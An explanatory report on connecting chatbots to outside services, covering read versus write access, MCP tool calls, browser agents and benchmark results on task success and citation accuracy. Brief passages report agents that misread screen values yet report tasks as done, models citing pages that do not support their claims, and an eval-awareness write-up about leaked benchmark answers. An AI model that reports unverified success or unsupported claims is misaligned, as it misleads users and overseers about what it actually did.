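# Chatbots that act in third-party services: from reading data to changing it

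## What changes when a chatbot can write as well as read

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on language models, which have learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Since 2023 their makers have been connecting them to online services that someone else runs, such as a mail provider, a shop, a bank or a company's customer database. Some connections only let the chatbot look things up, while others let it send a message, change a booking or delete a file.

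When OpenAI introduced its first connections to outside services, it explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that a language model can only "emit text", and that following any instructions in the text takes "another process". This process is ordinary software that picks out the parts of the model's output formatted as requests, carries them out, and adds the results to the conversation as more text. Everything a chatbot does in a service therefore passes through conventional code that people write and can restrict.

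### Reading a calendar, then changing it

Suppose a user has connected a chatbot to an online calendar and asks what appointments they have on Thursday. The chatbot's software has already given the model a description of the requests it may make, including one that lists appointments. The model writes that request for Thursday's date, and the software sends it to the calendar's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. The calendar returns three appointments, which the model uses to write its answer. Nothing in the calendar has changed, so the connector (the link between the chatbot and the service) needs only read access, which is permission to retrieve data without changing it.

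Now the user asks to move the dentist appointment from Thursday to Friday at ten. The model needs the same list again to find the right entry, then produces a second request with the entry and its new time. The connector needs write access to make this change. Write access is permission to create, change, send, buy or delete something in a service. Mechanically, writing differs very little from reading. The model produces a few more words, and the same software forwards them to the same API.

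A chatbot's mistakes are harder to catch and undo when it can write as well as read. If a chatbot with read-only access to a calendar mixes up two Thursdays, it gives the user a wrong answer, which the user can catch by opening the calendar. If it has write access and moves an appointment to the wrong Thursday, the calendar itself is wrong, and opening it won't reveal the mistake. If the appointment has other guests, the calendar may already have emailed them, and moving the entry back does not unsend those emails. The chat may be the only remaining record of the old time.

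Errors in reading also cause errors in writing, because the model has to find an item, such as a dentist appointment, before it can change it. A connector that reads badly will make bad changes even if the part that writes is carefully built.

Read access still carries risk, because it exposes whatever is in the account. OpenAI's 2023 launch included a plugin that searched a user's own documents. OpenAI noted that the plugin had no "external effects" and that the main risk was "data authorization and privacy", which seems a fair description of read access in general. Write access adds a risk to the contents of the account and to everyone the account holder deals with.

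### GET and POST

The web made a similar distinction between reading and writing long before chatbots. When someone opens a page, the browser sends a GET request to retrieve whatever is at that address. When someone submits a form, the browser usually sends a POST request, which carries data for the service to process, such as an order, a comment or a password. HTTP, the protocol that defines both, has other request types for replacing, amending and deleting a record, and many calendar APIs would require one of these for moving a dentist appointment.

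By convention, HTTP GET requests only retrieve data, so a simple way to let a chatbot read but not write is to allow GET requests and block all others. OpenAI applied this rule to the web browser it built for ChatGPT in March 2023. The browser could open pages but not submit forms, a restriction that OpenAI said "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain safety risks.

GET is only roughly the same as reading, because nothing in the protocol stops a service from changing data when it receives a GET request. Some programmers put an unsubscribe, a confirmation or even a deletion behind a plain link, so opening the address makes the change. A GET request can also send information out. If a chatbot opens an address that ends in a line copied from the user's mail, the website's owner receives that line.

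The rule also fails in the other direction, because some POST requests only read data. Many services accept complicated searches by POST because a long query fits badly into a web address. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which a service describes its tools to a chatbot and receives calls. Over the web, it sends those calls by POST whether they read or write. In *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reporting a fault noted that ChatGPT should have sent a POST request to get the list of available tools. A filter that allowed only GET would have blocked that connector before it read anything.

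MCP therefore lets a tool's developer label it as read-only. ChatGPT's developer mode, a setting for people who build and test connectors, treats every tool without this label as a write action, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. This is a cautious way to handle missing labels, but it doesn't catch wrong ones, because the label is only the developer's own description of the tool. A more reliable way to tell whether a connector can change anything is to find out what each operation does to the service's records, and to treat the request type and the label as clues.

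### How ChatGPT went from fetching to changing

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023. Twelve companies built the first ones, among them Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier, and OpenAI added its own browser and code interpreter. It restricted its own tools much more tightly than its partners' plugins. The browser could send only GET requests, and the code interpreter had no internet access. Third-party plugins could call their makers' APIs, and OpenAI gave booking flights and ordering food as examples. It also disclosed that its testers had found ways plugins could send fraudulent and spam emails if released without safeguards. A small group from a waiting list got access first. OpenAI began extending plugins to all subscribers of its paid Plus plan on 12 May 2023, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

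Plugins lasted about a year. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer start new conversations with them, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, according to the OpenAI forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI said that GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build) now had "full feature parity" with plugins, as quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. So ChatGPT could still call outside services, but through GPTs instead of plugins.

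The connectors that OpenAI added over the following year and a half mostly read data. In August 2025, for example, paying users could connect Gmail and Google Calendar so that ChatGPT could refer to them in its answers. In September 2025, developer mode allowed connectors to write data as well. By 11 September, Auth0, a company that sells login software, was explaining how to connect an MCP server to ChatGPT in this mode for both reading and writing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* show that it extended the same capability to organisations on 17 October, so that a company could build a connector that updated its customer records and then publish it to its staff.

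InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) described ChatGPT's built-in tools up to that point as limited "mainly" to reading or fetching data. The qualifier is needed because OpenAI already had a browser agent, a model that operates websites by reading pages, clicking and typing. On 4 September 2025, it had offered organisations a way to keep that agent off particular sites. On 29 September, it also let users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat. Developer mode added the ability to write through connectors to any service for which someone had built an MCP server.

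Write access came to ChatGPT unevenly. A batch of connectors that OpenAI released on 24 November 2025, including ones for the payment company Stripe and the planning tool Monday.com, could only fetch content. A connector released nine days later could create entries in Jira, a widely used system for tracking software work. The bigger step for ordinary offices came on 13 March 2026, when OpenAI added write actions to the Google and Microsoft apps in organisations' accounts. Once an administrator had switched these actions on, ChatGPT could draft emails in Outlook, create Google documents and spreadsheets, and set up meetings. By 8 April it could also send email from a shared Outlook mailbox and cancel or delete events on a shared calendar.

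Write actions are a broad category here, covering both email drafts and sent emails. A draft changes the user's mailbox without anyone else seeing it, whereas a sent email goes to another person.

The calendar example is now possible in ChatGPT. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI let iCloud users on every plan connect their calendars to check their schedule and update events. A month earlier, it had introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and act alone only within limits the user sets. Older documentation is confusing because the terms have changed. OpenAI renamed connectors "apps" in December 2025 and now uses "plugin" for a package that can contain apps, reusable instructions or both. OpenAI also offers several permission levels, from asking every time to allowing all actions.

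Write access is still limited in ChatGPT. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* reserved full MCP support for business and education workspaces and limited individual Pro subscribers to reading and fetching. The developer mode documentation, however, lists Pro and Plus accounts as eligible for both read and write tools. Developers would do well to test a connector on the type of account its users will have. Deep research, which compiles long reports, can use such connectors only to read. When OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to users' bank accounts in May 2026, it said that ChatGPT could not move money, pay bills or place trades.

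Other companies have taken a similar path. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of Google Calendar. An unofficial MCP server for it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024, within weeks of the protocol's release. Anthropic added a ready-made Google Calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, four months before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT. Stein also lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the large developers that support MCP.

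### How much of the use is writing

That history shows what companies have made possible, but it is harder to establish what people do with these capabilities. The largest attempt so far is the same study by Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer one or more tools to a chatbot or other agent. Developers had published the servers on GitHub and a registry called Smithery between November 2024 and February 2026.

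Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools by what each can do directly. Perception tools access and read data, for example to search for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data or help to plan. Action tools modify something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. To check the sorting, 14 people labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

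Developers still publish more tools for reading data than for changing it. About 51% of the tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. But action tools' share of usage rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

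"Usage" in the 65% figure means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers, so the figure does not show how much of agents' activity changes something. A download records that someone installed a server, but the server may then be called thousands of times or never. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. For example, if a calendar server has one tool for listing appointments and four for creating, moving, cancelling and sharing them, each installation counts as 80% action, even if the user only ever checks appointments.

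The sample also leans heavily towards programmers, with servers mainly for software development and IT making up 90% of downloads. The figures leave out servers that run remotely and need no download, and the ready-made connectors inside products like Claude, which are the ones an ordinary chatbot user is most likely to have. Stein accepts that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

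The definition of "action" is much broader than write access to a third-party service. It also includes file operations, logging in, and running code in an isolated environment. A coding assistant that edits a file on a programmer's own laptop counts as taking action, although no outside service has changed. A tool that controls a browser also counts, even when its owner uses it only to read web pages.

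The direction of the trend is more believable than the level. Those problems apply to the first month as much as to the last, so they do not obviously explain a rise of 38 percentage points, though a change in who was installing these servers could explain part of it. The data support the fairly modest conclusion that developers who install tools for agents increasingly install ones that can change things.

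Most of the action tools belong to occupations where mistakes have moderate consequences, such as managing computer systems. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would suggest. Stein counted 47 public servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, but did not measure how much money has passed through them.

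## How a request becomes an action in a service

A chatbot can change something in a service in two ways. The more common is a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out, usually through the service's API. The other is a browser agent, which works through the service's website. In both cases, the model reads the result of each action before it writes the next.

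Engineers call the software that runs this loop the harness. According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the harness also builds the model's input and tracks the task, so nobody has to guide each step.

Much of this design goes back to ReAct (Yao et al., 2022), a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) trained a model to insert API calls into its own text where the results helped it predict the words that followed.

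### Moving an appointment with a tool call

Take the calendar user from earlier, whose dentist appointment is now on Friday at ten. On Monday 7 December 2026 the user has second thoughts and types "move my dentist appointment to Thursday". Before the model receives this message, the harness puts a description of each available tool in front of it. Here is an invented one for changing a calendar entry:

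```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Change the time of one existing event. Use list_events first to find its ID.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "New start, local date and time"},
      "end": {"type": "string", "description": "New end, local date and time"}
    },
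    "required": ["event_id", "start", "end"]
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, a plain-text way of writing labelled values. The input schema lists the tool's arguments, the values the model has to fill in. The model can't inspect the calendar's code, so a vague description can lead it to misuse the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide suggests asking whether an intern could use the tool correctly given only the same text. The descriptions also take up room in the model's input, and OpenAI bills for them whether or not the model uses the tools.

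The model doesn't yet have the appointment's ID, so it first calls `list_events` for the week. The harness fetches the list, which includes a dentist appointment on Friday 11 December from 10:00 to 10:30, with the ID `evt_4821`. The model then writes a second call:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_4821",
    "start": "2026-12-10T10:00",
    "end": "2026-12-10T10:30"
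  }
}
```

The user never mentioned ten o'clock. The model has kept the old time, which is a sensible guess, but the dentist may have offered a different slot on Thursday. The model has also interpreted "Thursday" as the one three days away.

At this point the calendar is still unchanged, because the call is only text. The harness can check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. It can also ask the user for approval or refuse to run the call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls follow the schema reliably, and recommends always using it. But a call with the wrong Thursday in it is still valid JSON and will pass the format check.

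If the call passes, the harness adds the credentials for the user's account and sends the request to the calendar's API. The calendar runs its own checks, then returns the updated entry or an error. The harness passes this reply to the model along with the earlier conversation. The model can then tell the user that the appointment has moved, or make another call if something went wrong.

The connector's developer chooses what the reply contains, and OpenAI's guide allows anything from structured data to a plain sentence. This matters for write access because a connector that returns "done" before the calendar has confirmed the change will lead the model to report a success that may not have happened.

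A model can also write several calls in one turn, which saves time when the calls are independent, such as looking up appointments in two calendars. The calls that move the dentist appointment have to run in order, because the second needs an ID from the first. OpenAI lets developers switch off parallel calls, which seems a reasonable starting point for tools that change data.

### Plugin manifests, function calling and MCP

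The calendar tool above has a name, a description and a list of arguments. Tool interfaces have included roughly this information since 2023, but have differed in who writes it and which chatbots can use it.

To create a ChatGPT plugin, a service's developer published a manifest, a short file with one name and description for people and another for the model. In OpenAI's example of a to-do list plugin, the description for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The manifest also stated how to log in and linked to an OpenAPI specification, a standard document that lists the requests an API accepts. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT added the plugin's documentation to the conversation, and the model used it to write requests. A company could therefore connect an existing API without building a new one, though the manifest was in OpenAI's own format.

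Function calling, which OpenAI added to its developer API in June 2023, is for developers who build their own applications on a model. Their code sends the tool descriptions with the user's message and carries out any call the model returns. They don't have to tell the service that a language model is involved. The drawback is that they may have to write a separate integration for each pairing of application and service, or a hundred integrations to connect ten applications to ten services.

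Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to reduce this work. A service needs only one MCP server, and any chatbot with an MCP client can use its tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and input schema. The client then sends the model's chosen call to the server as a `tools/call` request. Function calling still takes place between the model and the harness, while MCP standardises communication between the harness and the server.

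A service can change its tools without any work by the chatbot's maker. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lets a server notify the client when its list of tools has changed, so that the client can fetch the new one. This is convenient for a developer fixing a bad description, but it also means that a company's staff may be using tools that differ from the ones the company reviewed.

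The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. Each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it, so no session has to be set up first. The new version also requires the tool's name to appear in the HTTP headers, which are labels sent outside the message itself (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Because every MCP call is a POST request, a company's network filter previously had to open each message to tell reads from writes. Now the filter can block `delete_event` by name, if someone has configured it with the names to block.

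A server can also interrupt a call to request a missing detail or a confirmation. In the dentist example, the calendar could return a question about whether to keep the ten o'clock slot, and the client would add the user's answer and repeat the call.

MCP leaves the design of each tool to its developer, apart from some optional labels for risk. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) describes a test with four simulated shops. Each shop's server had its own function names, argument names and result format, as it would if the shops were independent companies. All the calls used the same protocol, but the model still had to work out what each shop's names and results meant.

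### The same appointment through a browser

A browser agent uses a browser that is logged in to the user's account and a few general actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and opening an address, so it doesn't need a dedicated calendar tool. At the start of each step, it receives the page as a screenshot or as text. The text is usually the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers produce for screen readers. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes the standard design as one model call per step, which takes the current page and the history so far and produces the next action.

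To move the dentist appointment, the agent might go through these steps:

1. It finds the appointment in Friday's column and clicks it.
2. A small panel opens, and the agent clicks the edit button.
3. A form appears, and the agent clicks the date.
4. A month view opens, and the agent clicks the 10th.
5. The form now shows Thursday, and the agent clicks "Save".
6. The calendar reappears with the appointment on Thursday, and the agent reports back.

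Clicking through the page takes six model calls, compared with three for the tool route, and a pop-up about notifying guests would add another. Each call has to process a new view of the page. The calendar doesn't change until the click at the fifth step. In a screenshot-based agent, the harness receives that click as a pair of screen coordinates, just like the four harmless clicks before it.

The agent that Hwang and colleagues built shortens the loop by treating a whole form as one action. The model picks the fields to fill, supplies a value for each, and reviews the completed form before submitting it. The agent also explores each website in advance to learn its layout, clicking every distinct element it finds, up to set limits, and recording what happens. This would need care in a live account, where one of those clicks may delete something.

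### Speed, cost and success rates

Steiner and colleagues built shops that agents could use through either web pages or MCP tools, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The tasks ranged from finding a product to paying for it. Averaged over four models from 2025, the agent that used web pages took 291 seconds and cost $0.52 per task, while the agent with MCP tools took 62 seconds and cost $0.27. The MCP agent also scored higher on tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out, at 0.92 out of 1 against 0.77. When the shopper's request was vague, it scored slightly lower, at 0.59 against 0.63.

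Part of the time saved may come from better search, since the researchers gave the MCP servers their own search engine while the browser agent had to use each shop's search box. The exact costs will also have changed with newer models. But a browser agent still has to read pages designed for people, which is the main reason it is slower.

It is less obvious which route completes more tasks. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software, first with only mouse and keyboard actions and then with 158 MCP tools as well. Agents with tools could choose between a tool and a click at every step. With a limit of 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 8.3% of tasks without the tools and 20.4% with them. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was already much better at using the screen, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps, but its average number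 of steps fell from about 25 to about 20.

These tools probably suited the tasks better than a real service's tools would. Jia and colleagues had o3 solve the test's tasks in code and turned 72 of its solutions into candidate tools. They then added tools from existing servers and manually removed any that fitted only one task.

*OSWorld-MCP* reports a "tool invocation rate" of 36.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Jia and colleagues define this rate as the share of all tasks that the agent completed and in which it chose correctly whether to use a tool. A failed task lowers the rate even if the agent called every tool correctly. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it chose correctly in most of its successes. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) misreads the rate when it cites it as showing that even strong models use tools on only 36.3% of tasks.

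*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen, and others only typed commands written for each application. The results at first appear to favour the screen. The best screen agent, running GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds on average. The best command agent, running the newer GPT-5.5, took 188 seconds but completed only 48.2%. GPT-5.4 completed 24.3% with commands.

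The commands seem to have been a bigger problem than the models. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the automatic checker tested. After the researchers added the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%, well above the best screen agent. They used the checker's requirements to find the gaps, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect. The tests also used desktop programs such as LibreOffice, and online services may behave differently. Even so, a calendar connector that can create events but not move them has the same kind of gap.

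The difference can almost disappear when both routes offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran Google's Gemini Flash models on four sets of tasks, including navigating a simulated building and marking objects in video. The screen and text versions offered the same functions, and their scores were within four points of each other on every set. These tasks are very different from booking a dentist appointment, but the result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that coverage accounts for much of the gap.

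Agents have also become much better at using screens. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its first screen-operating agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, the desktop test on which Jia and colleagues built theirs, while people completed 72.4%. By July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) had reported that its agent scored 79.5% on a revised version of the test, second to Claude Opus 4.8. The Qwen agent could mix typed commands with clicks, so its score doesn't reflect screen use alone. Still, it would be a mistake to reject browser agents in late 2026 because of their poor results in early 2025.

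Tasks that span several applications may still favour commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks and found that commands did better overall, which is unsurprising because the tasks were picked to suit typed commands. No agent working from screenshots completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps, apparently because each screenshot showed only one app and the agents lost track of the others. Moving an appointment after checking an email from the dentist would be such a task.

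### Wrong tools, wrong arguments and wrong buttons

With a tool interface, the model can pick the wrong tool. If the user asks it to move the dentist appointment from Friday to Thursday, it might call `create_event` for Thursday and leave the Friday entry in place, so the user has two appointments. The risk grows when several connectors offer similar tools. OpenAI suggests that people testing a connector in ChatGPT say which tool they prefer, for example by telling it to use the calendar's event tool for meetings and not the reminder tool. It also advises developers to include "Use this when…" guidance in each tool's description.

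Too many tools make it harder for a model to choose among them. Jia and colleagues normally gave the model only the tools relevant to the application it was using. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. They attribute the drop to the length of the combined descriptions, which they say made the model less likely to use tools at all. The exact size of the drop doesn't mean much, because the result comes from one 2025 model and shuffling the order of the tools alone moved its score by about two points.

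OpenAI's guide still recommends having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. For larger collections, OpenAI offers tool search, which lets the model look up tools and load their descriptions only when needed. A company with a dozen connectors will quickly exceed 20 tools, and switching off the ones a team never uses is an easy first step.

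Wrong arguments are harder to spot because the call looks normal. The ID may belong to the dental hygienist instead of the dentist, or the date may be a week late. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in anything the software already has. If a customer selects an order from a menu and then asks for a refund, the developer's code can attach the order number, so the model only has to request the refund. Similarly, a calendar app could supply the ID of the appointment the user has open.

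A browser agent can make all these mistakes in a different form, such as typing the wrong date into a field, and it can also click the wrong button. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the effect of a click depends on factors such as the window's layout, timing and passing notifications. If a banner loads at the top of the page after the agent takes its screenshot, everything below it moves down, and a click meant for "Edit" may land on something else.

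Zhou and colleagues classified 80 failures of the best agent on each route. For the command agent, 93.8% came from commands that were missing or didn't do what their documentation promised. For the screen agent, 61.3% came from doing things in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early, and the other 38.7% from being unable to find or operate the right control. A developer can fix a missing command once for everyone, but the screen agent may repeat a mistake like stopping before "Save" on any site.

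### Choosing a route

The main argument for a browser agent is that it can use any website the user can log in to, including old internal systems that will never have an API. MCP tools exist only where someone has built them, and they may cover only part of what the website can do. Before choosing MCP tools, it helps to compare them with the changes users will request. A connector that handles nine out of ten of those changes may be enough, as long as the chatbot tells users when it can't make the change they asked for.

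The main argument for tools is that their permissions are easier to restrict. An administrator can allow `update_event` and leave out `delete_event`, and the harness can inspect the arguments of each call, for example to block changes to events with outside guests. A browser agent logged in as the user can generally do whatever the user can do on that site. Blocking a whole site is easy, but blocking one button requires working out what each click will do before it happens. A log of tool calls also lists what the model tried to change and when, while a log of clicks is hard to interpret without the screenshots.

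A tool interface is usually the better choice for write access when it covers the task, because it's faster and an administrator can limit it more precisely. A browser agent makes more sense for a site without a suitable API, preferably on tasks where a wrong click would be easy to undo. For a rare change with high stakes, such as closing a bank account, it may be best to connect neither and have the chatbot list the steps for the user to carry out. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, complains that this turns the user into the model's "hands" and leaves the model working from incomplete information, but the user may well accept both drawbacks in such a case.

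Many agents now combine the two routes. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested one such system, with GPT-5.4, on 28 Mac tasks that the researchers selected because they required the graphical interface. The system completed 25 of them at an average cost of $0.72, while a comparison system completed 24 at $1.49. A difference of one task is weak evidence about which system succeeds more often, but the hybrid system cost about half as much. Even on these tasks, only about a fifth of the hybrid system's actions went through the visual interface. Half went through the accessibility outline, and the rest were typed commands.

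*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that hybrid agents prefer structured calls, use the screen only when they have to, and apply the same policy to both. Without a shared policy, an administrator could remove `delete_event` from the calendar connector, but a chatbot with a browser logged in to the same calendar could still open the website and click "Delete".

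## Starting with read access: web browsing and connected accounts

The easiest way to stop a chatbot from deleting the wrong event is to give it no tools that can delete. In a read-only deployment, the harness gives the model only tools that search and fetch. The chatbot can still look up a dentist's holiday hours and find the appointment in the user's calendar and the email that confirmed it. A read-only deployment is also a low-risk way to test these lookups before adding write access, which relies on them too.

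The best models are now very good at finding information, but the evidence is more mixed on whether they report it correctly and cite a source that supports it.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the user asks whether the dentist is open on Christmas Eve. The model writes a search query, perhaps the name of the practice and "Christmas opening hours 2026", and the harness sends it to a search engine. The search engine returns results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a line or two of text from the page). The model chooses one, ideally the practice's own site and not an old directory entry, and the harness fetches the page as text. The model then looks for the holiday hours and writes an answer with a link. If the page doesn't help, it tries another result or a new query.

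*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of this, built at OpenAI. The researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only browser with ten commands. The model could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or stop. Another command, "Quote", produced the citations. If the quoted text was on the page, the software saved it with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotations and wrote its answer. It could answer only if it had at least one quotation.

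The software's check stopped the model from saving an invented quotation, though the model could still misinterpret a real one. The researchers wanted references mainly so that graders could judge the answers' accuracy without doing their own research, and users need them for the same reason. In 56% of comparisons, the graders preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser. That model's answers were true 75% of the time on a separate set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions.

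Current chatbots follow much the same steps through ordinary tool calls, but they often don't open the page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. With its normal web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. In one case, the researchers gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although PayPal had had a new CEO since 1 March.

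Across the seven model set-ups compared on identical search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could explain some of that gap, but a smaller experiment suggests that reading the page helps. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its input.

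Luna skipped the pages in only 9.9% of cases when the researchers gave it their own search tools and fixed results. A product's search setup therefore seems to strongly affect whether the model opens pages. A developer who controls the harness could require the model to open a page before it answers.

### What BrowseComp asks

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used test of how well AI systems can find obscure facts on the web. It has 1,266 questions with short answers, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. The question writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question that was "hard to find but easy to verify", as InfoQ (2025) explained. An invented example is "Which dentist once played second-division football, later opened a practice in a port town and published a cookbook?"

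OpenAI's Deep Research solved about half of the questions in 2025. The later scores below come from a mid-2026 comparison by R&D World, which used the developers' own reports, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026.

| Date | Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% alone, 88.5% with several agents |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% alone, 93.3% with several agents |
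| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

The top three September scores are too close to rank the models. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran the test separately in August and got 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%. That was its best result from several combinations of model, search provider and search limit. A BrowseComp score therefore depends on the search tools as well as the model, and a company that uses a cheaper search provider may not get the same results.

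Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that some of the answers have also leaked onto the public web, where a model can come across them while searching. In November 2026, the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page used a different search test, WANDR. Fable 5.2 scored 82.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.3%, so the leading models' scores on WANDR still differ clearly.

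A high BrowseComp score is only mildly encouraging for someone connecting a chatbot to a mail account. The test uses public web pages and grades only a short final answer, so a model can get full marks on a question while citing a page that doesn't support its answer.

### Whether the source supports the answer

The simplest citation error is a link that does not open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten systems, most of them from 2025. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links did not open, and 3–13% had no copy in the Internet Archive and so had probably never existed. Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking links and let it correct its answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

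A chatbot can cite a working link to a relevant page that doesn't support its claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write research reports, then compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5.

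More searching lowered the share of the models' claims that were supported. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. A language model graded the claims and failed those with missing or uncertain support as well as those the page contradicted, so some of the failed claims may be true. The researchers also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though it may not have been meant to cover them all. The fall with more searching is harder to dismiss, although longer reports may have had more of these uncited sentences.

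In research systems with several agents, a claim can also lose its source when one agent writes a note without a citation and the next relies on it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates this error from invention, which is useful because a developer can fix the missing citations by making every agent pass on its sources.

Chatbots are much more accurate on short factual questions than in long reports. With its normal search, Luna correctly answered 93.5% of the direct questions from Walters and colleagues that it didn't decline. Across all question types, 2.6% of its graded answers were contradicted by the page they cited. Luna may be somewhat less accurate in everyday use, because most of the test questions required a fixed answer format that made it less likely to accept false claims.

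Users can catch many of the remaining errors by opening the link. When models gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. The error in the PayPal answer would have been harder to catch because Luna cited an old article on PayPal's own site, so a user would also have had to check the article's date.

Newer models still occasionally misread what is on the screen. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents lost most of their points by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway, so a confident closing message is poor evidence that the agent read the page correctly.

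### Searching live or searching a copy

A public search engine can't access a user's mail or calendar, so the chatbot has to search the account itself. It can send a live request to the service when the user asks a question, or search an index, a copy of the account's data that the chatbot's maker prepared in advance. Microsoft calls these "federated" and "synced" connectors. OpenAI recommends syncing when speed matters and the organisation has approved the content for copying. Without syncing, ChatGPT makes a one-time request to the service.

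An index is only as current as its last update. If the dental practice moves an appointment on Monday morning and the index last copied the calendar on Sunday night, the chatbot will give the old time. It may link to the right calendar entry, which now shows a different time. A live request avoids this delay, and Microsoft cites up-to-date answers as a main reason to use one. But live search often depends on the service's own search function. If that function matches only exact words, a search for "dentist" may miss an email signed "Harbour Dental".

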